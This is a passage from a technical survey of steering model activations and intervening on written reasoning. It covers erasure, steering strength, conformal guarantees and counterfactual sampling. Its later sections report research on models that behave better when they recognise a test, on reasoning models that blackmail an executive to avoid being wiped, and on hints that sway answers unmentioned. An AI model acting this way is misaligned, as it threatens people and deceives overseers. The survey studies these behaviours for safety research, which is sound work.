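h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

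LEACE moves each activation along d by an amount that depends on how the coordinates vary together. In the example, it turns (x, y) into (y, y), using y to work out which part of x is unrelated to toxicity and keeping that part. Setting x to 0 would also equalise the averages, but it would destroy that part and make the average squared change 3, compared with 2 for LEACE.

A simpler form of erasure subtracts an activation's component along the steering direction. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that this is identical to LEACE when the activations have mean zero, every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, and in the example the simpler form sets x to 0.

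Erasure can also be the wrong goal. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer recognise toxic text might produce more of it.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

Two groups with the same average can still differ in spread. Suppose that, along one coordinate, toxic activations have a standard deviation of 2 and non-toxic ones a standard deviation of 1, and that both are normally distributed. After a shift aligns the averages, about 13% of the toxic activations lie more than 3 units from the shared average, compared with 0.3% of the non-toxic ones. A classifier that measures distance from that average could still identify many toxic texts.

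Singh and colleagues' second theorem gives the smallest affine change that matches both the averages and the covariances. If Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, the map is

h → μ₀ + W(h − μ₁), with W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

With a single coordinate, W is the ratio of the standard deviations, here ½. If toxic activations average 1 and non-toxic ones average −1, the map sends a toxic activation of 3 to −1 + ½ × (3 − 1) = 0, whereas the simple shift sends it to 1.

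The same formula appears in optimal transport, which looks for the way to turn one distribution into another that moves the points as little as possible. If both groups are normally distributed, the map gives the steered activations exactly the distribution of the target group. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that when the covariances are equal, W has no effect and the map just adds the ordinary steering vector.

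Abdullaev and colleagues argue that a single steering vector fails when a concept forms several clusters. Suppose harmful requests have activations near 0 and near 10, and the matching targets are near 2 and near 8. Both groups average 5, so the vector between the averages is zero and steering with it does nothing. Optimal transport would move the first cluster up by 2 and the second down by 2. They derive such a map for mixtures of normal distributions, and their method gave better control than a single vector on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. But the working version replaces the covariances with distances between cluster centres and uses approximate weights, so the optimality proof doesn't cover it.

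### Switching concepts in text and images

A common way to replace one concept with another is to reflect activations across the boundary between them. Suppose an image generator's activations have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlations, and the first coordinate represents horses and the second motorcycles. Reflection turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), so a horse becomes a motorcycle, but it also turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), so a request for a motorcycle produces a horse.

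MidSteer is a method for switching in only one direction. Let c₁ be the covariance between the activations and a label for the first concept, and c₂ the same for the second. Gaintseva and colleagues look for the affine map that changes the activations least while giving the first label the covariance c₂. For one pair of concepts, their solution simplifies to

h + (c₂ − c₁) × [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁].

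In the example, this turns (x, y) into (0, x + y). Horses become motorcycles, and motorcycles stay where they are. The theorem doesn't guarantee that motorcycles stay, because its only constraint concerns the first label. If the two concepts overlapped, the map would move motorcycles too.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the horse example on SDXL, an image generator. LEACE-Switch is their version of reflection that accounts for correlations. The score, from a separate model, measures how well an image matches the word "motorcycle". The last column gives the Fréchet distance between steered and unsteered images.

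| Method | Score on horse prompts | Score on motorcycle prompts | Change in motorcycle images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | None |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 |

All three methods replaced horses with motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles alone.

The experiments also switched violence to peace in SDXL and toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest strength reported for both, MidSteer reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, compared with 20.8 for reflection, although it also changed the images most. It reduced the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while reflection slightly increased it. However, these tests used five times the strength in the theorem. At that strength the map no longer meets the constraint that defines the optimum, so the results support the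 method experimentally but do not follow from the proof.

### Why the theorems don't cover the output

All of these theorems concern the distribution of activations at the point of intervention. Later layers are non-linear, and they can recover differences that a linear classifier can't detect. Suppose that after erasure the toxic activations are 2 or −2, equally often, and the others are 1 or −1. Both groups have an average of 0, so the erasure is perfect by the standard of the theorem. But two ReLU neurons can compute

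ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) = |h|,

which is 2 for toxic text and 1 for other text.

Steering the last layer, as Singh and colleagues did in their toxicity experiment, avoids this problem. The logits depend almost linearly on the last activations, so equal average activations give roughly equal average logits. But equal average logits can still give different average probabilities. If the log-odds of a toxic word are −4 on every prompt, its probability is 1.8%. If they are 0 on half of the prompts and −8 on the other half, the average log-odds are still −4, but the average probability is 25%.

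Matching the whole distribution would remove both problems at a single position, but only if the activations were normally distributed. The model also generates many tokens, each of which changes the input for the next. Moving the steered states back towards natural ones doesn't guarantee anything about the output either.

Claims about text and images therefore rest on experiments. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) steered Flux.1, a family of image generators, away from nudity. They computed the steering vectors from 135 pairs of prompts and tested them on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. In the faster of the two models, the number of detected nude body parts fell from 612 to 105, while the best fine-tuning method left more than three times as many. Stronger steering removed more nudity but reduced image quality and the match with the prompt. The paper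 also shows that intervening at its chosen point recreates the desired activation exactly for a single pair of prompts, but this doesn't guarantee any limit on how many nude images the model produces on new prompts.

### How strong should the steering be?

The theorems about averages fix the length of the vector, but engineers usually multiply it by a strength α and adjust α by trial and error. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed what happens as α grows. Their model is much simpler than a transformer. Each token belongs to one concept, each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, the logits are a linear function of the activation, and the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

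Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z on the prompts that show the desired concept, minus its average on the contrasting prompts. Steering then multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an experimenter steers towards negative reviews, and the model chooses between three words:

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
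|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 2 | 1.0% | 25.9% | 93.9% |
| "bad" | 1 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 5.7% |
| "fine" | 0 | 90.0% | 42.6% | 0.4% |

As the strength α increases, the probability of "bad" rises and then falls, even though it is a negative word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens to every token except those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. The total probability of the desired concept always rises with α, but at high strengths the model repeats a few extreme words, so the best strength is intermediate. Where each peak falls depends on the prompt, and no single strength is best for all prompts.

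They also calculate the cost. For small α, the model's average loss in predicting ordinary text rises by

½ α² × (the average variance of M over the model's predictions).

Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. The damage has no term proportional to α because the simplified model already predicts its data perfectly, so any change makes it worse. A real model isn't perfect, and the proof doesn't exclude a small improvement, but in the real models tested, the measured loss rose in both directions from α = 0.

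Another result applies to standard transformers without these simplifications. Each layer normalises the length of its input, so at very high strengths the steering vector makes the rest of the input negligible. The logits then approach fixed values that depend only on the vector, not on the prompt.

### Variation between behaviours and prompts

In experiments on eleven models, the probability that a response showed the desired concept mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve. In some cases the probability fell again because the model started to produce punctuation. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that trait expression rose with steering strength and then declined. Success varied greatly between types of behaviour, and how well the vector separated the two sets of examples didn't predict it.

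Averages also hide differences between prompts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured how steering changed the difference between the logits of answers that did and didn't show a behaviour. The effect varied widely, and on some prompts it was the opposite of what was intended. The 2026 theory accounts for differences in the best steering strength but not for these reversals, because in its simplified model stronger steering always makes the desired concept more likely.

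Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest strength at which the output is still coherent, then choosing the strength below it that best expresses the concept without exceeding a fixed loss of quality. This narrows the search, but it doesn't show how often the chosen strength will fail on new prompts.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control provides such a limit without any assumptions about the model's internal workings. It extends the kind of guarantee that Dobriban described for refusals to any loss between 0 and 1. The engineer tests a range of settings on n calibration prompts and chooses the smallest setting for which

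(total loss on the calibration prompts) / (n + 1) ≤ r − 1/(n + 1),

where r is the highest acceptable average loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates this rule and the conditions for it.

Suppose the setting is the steering strength, and the loss is 1 for a toxic answer and 0 for any other. With 99 calibration prompts and a limit of 5%, the total loss divided by 100 may be at most 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, so the engineer can accept up to four toxic answers. The subtracted 0.01 allows for a fifth failure on the next prompt, which would make 5 in 100. If the prompts are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of a toxic answer is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration prompts, even zero toxic answers would not be enough to meet the limit.

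Like the refusal guarantee, this one fails if users start sending new kinds of prompt, such as new jailbreaks. It also holds only on average. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to flag unsupported sentences in medical summaries, and Bedi, Lin and colleagues note that it doesn't control the error for any particular document or group of patients. A steered model could similarly meet a 5% limit overall but fail on 40% of the prompts in a rare language. They also show that adding an uncalibrated threshold to a calibrated one can invalidate the guarantee. Adding another steering vector after calibration would carry the same risk.

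### Steering can make answers worse again

The original rule also requires that the loss never rise as the setting increases. For steering, this means that a higher strength must never turn a good answer into a bad one on any prompt. This condition is doubtful even for toxicity, and it fails if the loss also counts incoherent answers.

Without this condition, an engineer who tries many strengths can find one that qualifies by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% at every strength. The chance of at most four failures in 99 prompts is about 2.5% at any one strength. But if the engineer tries 100 strengths and the failures are independent between them, the chance that at least one qualifies is about 92%.

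Angelopoulos's 2026 extension replaces the condition with stability, which limits how much the loss can change when one prompt enters or leaves the calibration set. For a general loss, the engineer chooses from a fixed list of settings, one of which must have zero loss on every prompt. Refusing to answer could be that setting if a refusal counts as safe. The resulting limit is looser. With 11 settings and 99 independent prompts, a 5% limit becomes about 25%, and with 10,000 prompts it becomes about 7.3%. Smoothly changing losses allow tighter limits, but a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 isn't smooth.

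Fixed-sequence testing, which Bedi and colleagues use for a different part of their system, may suit steering better. The engineer orders the strengths before seeing the results, tests in that order whether each one's failure rate is below the limit, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. With 95% confidence, every strength that passed is within the limit, even if the failure rate rises and falls along the list. This is stricter than a limit on the average. For a 5% limit and 99 independent prompts, an exact binomial test allows only one failure, while a limit on the average allows four.

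Nobody appears to have published a steering vector whose strength comes with either guarantee. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) introduces the closest method, value-filtered decoding, which changes the model's choice of tokens but not its activations. For each possible next token, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and the method removes the token if that estimate falls below a threshold. If the estimates are exact, the filter never makes answers less safe on average.

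Real estimates aren't exact, so Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control to choose the threshold. The loss is 1 if the filter would interfere with an answer that was already safe. Lowering the threshold never increases such interference, so the loss meets the original condition. The calibrated limit applies only to this unnecessary interference, so limiting unsafe answers would require calibrating a different loss.

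### Steering in alignment tests

Developers also use steering to test models before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so testers suppress the direction that represents being tested and check whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Such a test needs control directions, because steering can worsen behaviour simply by disrupting the model. A random vector of the same length may be too weak a control. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the damage depends on how much the vector changes the logits, and a random vector may change them much less than one computed from real prompts. A stricter control would use a vector for an unrelated concept, scaled to raise the loss on ordinary text as much as the steering vector does. Vectors for related ideas, such as fiction or suspicious requests, would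 help show whether the effect is specific to the concept of being tested.

If behaviour gets worse only with the intended vector, this is good evidence that the model's recognition of the test had been influencing its behaviour. No change is harder to interpret, because the model may still recognise the test. Subtracting the same vector from every activation preserves the difference between activations on test prompts and ordinary prompts, and even perfect linear erasure can leave information that later layers recover. Testers therefore also need to check whether the steered model still recognises tests, for example by asking it or by looking for mentions of testing in its written reasoning.

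## How should one intervene on written reasoning, which the model samples at random?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and everything it writes later depends on that text. The text is therefore a mediator between the prompt and the answer. An experimenter can intervene by editing it and letting the model continue from the edit.

Unlike an activation, each token of written reasoning is sampled at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer each time. People can also read the text, which makes an edit easier to describe. After the edit, the model keeps writing and can restore an idea that the experimenter removed or reject one that they added. Positivity is less of a problem than for activations, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability and so could in principle have written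 any edited text. However, a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, would have a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁰.

### The effect of a sentence

Suppose a model has written part of its reasoning and its next sentence is S. The effect of S on an answer is the difference between two probabilities:

P(answer | earlier text, S) − P(answer | earlier text, another sentence).

To estimate a sentence's effect on the answer, the experimenter has the model continue many times from the original sentence and many times from a replacement, then compares how often it gives that answer. If the model also samples the replacement, confounding is not a concern, because only chance decides which sentence follows the same earlier text. The replacement is then a random draw, so the comparison estimates an interventional effect.

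With 100 continuations of each version and answers near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 14 points either way, so this design can detect only large effects of single sentences. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 5,000 continuations of each version.

When there are more than two possible answers, researchers often compare the distributions by their KL divergence. This is never negative, so chance differences between samples make it look larger on average than it is. For example, two samples of 100 from the same even split between two answers have an average divergence of about 0.01, although the true divergence is zero.

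### Resampling every sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this design to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. For each sentence in these chains, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. The model sometimes replaced the omitted sentence with one that meant the same thing, so they kept only replacements whose similarity to the original was below the median.

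Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed uncertainty, for example by reconsidering an earlier step, had larger effects than sentences in which it performed calculations. With an older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, calculations appeared to matter most.

One problem shows why the methods give different results. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations with the correct answer rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point misses the effect because the model has not yet done the conversion.

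Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effects through later sentences. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The average rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected because they measure different effects, but blocking attention also puts the model in an unnatural state.

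### Ideas that return after removal

If a model restates a removed idea two sentences later, resampling will make the idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again wherever the idea reappeared, until it no longer did. They call the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They measure the idea's effect by comparing runs that contain the original sentence with runs in which the idea never appears.

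In their scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model at 5pm. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the runs ended in blackmail, this would change the blackmail rate by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

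The high score for plans may be partly an artifact of the measure. If a model always writes out its plan just before it threatens someone, no run without a plan will contain a threat, so an early planning sentence will score highly even if it has no effect. This problem can't explain the low score for self-preservation, so that result is more convincing. However, the self-preservation score covers only the effect that passes through these sentences. The email about the shutdown could still influence the model without any written statement about survival, and Macar and colleagues do not treat the result as definitive.

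### Hand-written and resampled edits

Researchers often test reasoning by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. The model may hardly ever write such a sentence at that point, which makes the insertion much like an activation outside the natural distribution. Macar and colleagues compared hand-written insertions with sentences that the model itself produced at the same point. To get the model's sentences, they sampled many candidates and kept those that expressed the intended idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried sentences from other models and from the same model in other contexts.

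In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, inserting sentences from elsewhere usually had little effect on the outcome. Resampling sentences in place had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how the surrounding text responded to each insertion. In the remaining cases, the text mentioned the inserted sentence but the plan did not change.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored / plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored / plan changed | Mathematics: ignored / plan changed |
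|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and hand-written ones least often, so resampling does not have an advantage in every domain. A sentence that the model writes at that point in its reasoning may also express a more specific doubt than a stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this," so part of the advantage may come from the sentence's content rather than its origin. The best choice also depends on the question. A developer who plans to insert a fixed warning needs to know the effect of that exact warning, however unnatural it is.

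### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Part of a prompt can influence a model's answer even when the written reasoning doesn't mention it. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They compared 100 runs with the hint to 100 without, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs ending in the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

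They then copied the first sentence of this reasoning into the prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. If a is the prompt with the hint, a' the prompt without it, M the written reasoning and Y the probability of the hinted answer, this estimates the pure indirect effect,

Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')).

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers copied more of the text, rather than jumping at one sentence. They conclude that the hint biases many small steps, and call this "nudged reasoning".

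Their choice of examples weakens this conclusion. Any reasoning that ends in B will push the model towards B as more of it is copied, even if the model wrote it without a hint. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without a hint and 40% with one, so the hint's total effect is 20 points. Copying randomly chosen, complete chains of thought from the hinted runs would give B about 40% of the time, an indirect effect of 20 points. Copying only those that end in B would give B almost every time, an apparent effect of about 80 points. A fair test would copy randomly chosen reasoning from both prompts. Better evidence for nudging is that, across the full set of runs, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with the hint.

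In a second study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose names suggested different genders and ethnicities. Runs containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A regression on the kinds of sentences in the reasoning attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black female and White male candidates to the written reasoning. Because the regression used recorded text without resampling, it needs the same assumptions about confounding as a medical study.

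### Readable text can still mislead

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's reasoning influence later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from solutions to simple mathematics problems and checked whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a later point. In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Eighty people tried to pick the influential sentence from four options and were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

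The answer key is not fully reliable, because Levy and colleagues eliminated randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token. A sentence that lowers a token's probability from 51% to 49% can then count as influential, while one that lowers it from 99% to 60% may not. Participants might do better if the test compared distributions instead. Still, the result is a reason to measure a sentence's effect rather than judge it by reading.

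### What would this same run have said?

Resampling shows how an edit changes the probabilities of different outcomes, but not what would have happened in one particular run, such as one that ended in blackmail, if the model had written a different sentence. To find that out, the experimenter has to change the sentence but keep the random noise that was used to select the other tokens.

This requires a model of how the noise selects a token, and different noise models can fit the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, demonstrate this with four outcomes, which can stand for four tokens:

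| Token | Probability before the edit | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 25% |
| D | 20% | 50% |

One way to sample is to lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. Suppose the run produced B. If the order is A, B, C, D, the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. After the edit, C occupies that stretch, so the run would have produced C. If the order is A, B, D, C, then D occupies that stretch after the edit, and the run would have produced D. The two samplers have the same probabilities as each other, both before and after the edit, so we could not tell them apart from any number of ordinary runs.

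The first answer is odd, because the edit made C less likely and left B unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, which rules it out. The outcome may switch to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to that of the original. The Gumbel-max method satisfies this condition. It selects

the token t with the largest log p(t) + g(t),

where p(t) is the token's probability and each g(t) is an independent draw from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel. To find the counterfactual, the experimenter keeps the values of g and changes p. In the example, the run would still have produced B with a probability of about 77% and would have switched to D with a probability of about 23%. The same facts therefore support three different answers.

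Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that if the sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score, and there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's token probabilities. But they acknowledge that other samplers are possible, including some that also satisfy counterfactual stability. An experimenter who runs the model can read the sampler's code, which a doctor cannot do for a patient. However, replacing the sampler with one that gives the same output probabilities would change the counterfactual, so the counterfactual partly describes the sampler rather than the model's reasoning.

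*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) saves the state of the random number generator at each token and reuses it after an edit. When the captain's name in a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct was changed from Lyra to Maeve, the next sentences stayed the same, but the ending changed from loss to a reunion with a lost love. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. Across 4,000 edited outputs, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original under both Gumbel-max and the line method, and Gumbel-max kept it closest.

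Ravfogel and colleagues start from finished text and infer which noise values could have produced it. They used this method to look for side effects of an edit that made a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. On unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, the edited model's counterfactual text differed from the original by about 10% to 15%. On sentences about the Louvre, 45.4% of the counterfactuals still mentioned Paris. Others changed more than the city, including one that also replaced the museum's founder and founding date.

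This approach suits small edits better than changes to an argument. Each noise value is tied to a token position, so inserting a longer sentence pairs the later noise with different words. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method also raises the probability of the token the model originally chose, as it did for B in the example. The method therefore favours the original wording, even when another wording would better preserve the meaning. For most questions about reasoning, the difference between two answer distributions is the safer quantity, because it is the same under every noise model that fits the probabilities.

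### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of text. Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, and CODI trains hidden states to match those of a model that writes its reasoning. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 4 billion parameters and set each of six reasoning vectors to zero, one at a time. On school mathematics problems, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the final answers for several models. On common-sense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Zero may not be a neutral value, so a changed answer may reflect disruption to the model's computation rather than the loss of a reasoning step.

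Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected the answer they could read from each later step. The strongest effects were mostly on the next step in written reasoning, but often several steps later in hidden reasoning, so removing a hidden step and inspecting only the next one could miss its main effect. The comparison is not exact, because they represented each written step by the hidden state at its last token, so changing a step left the rest of its sentence in place.

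Their results also depend on how they read the intermediate states. On yes-or-no questions, directly scoring the two answers suggested that the model settled on one early, but a separate probe showed substantial support for both until the last step.

Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so models may also rely less on the reasoning they do write out. Resampling the text can show when it has little effect on the answer, but finding what does affect the answer requires access to the activations.
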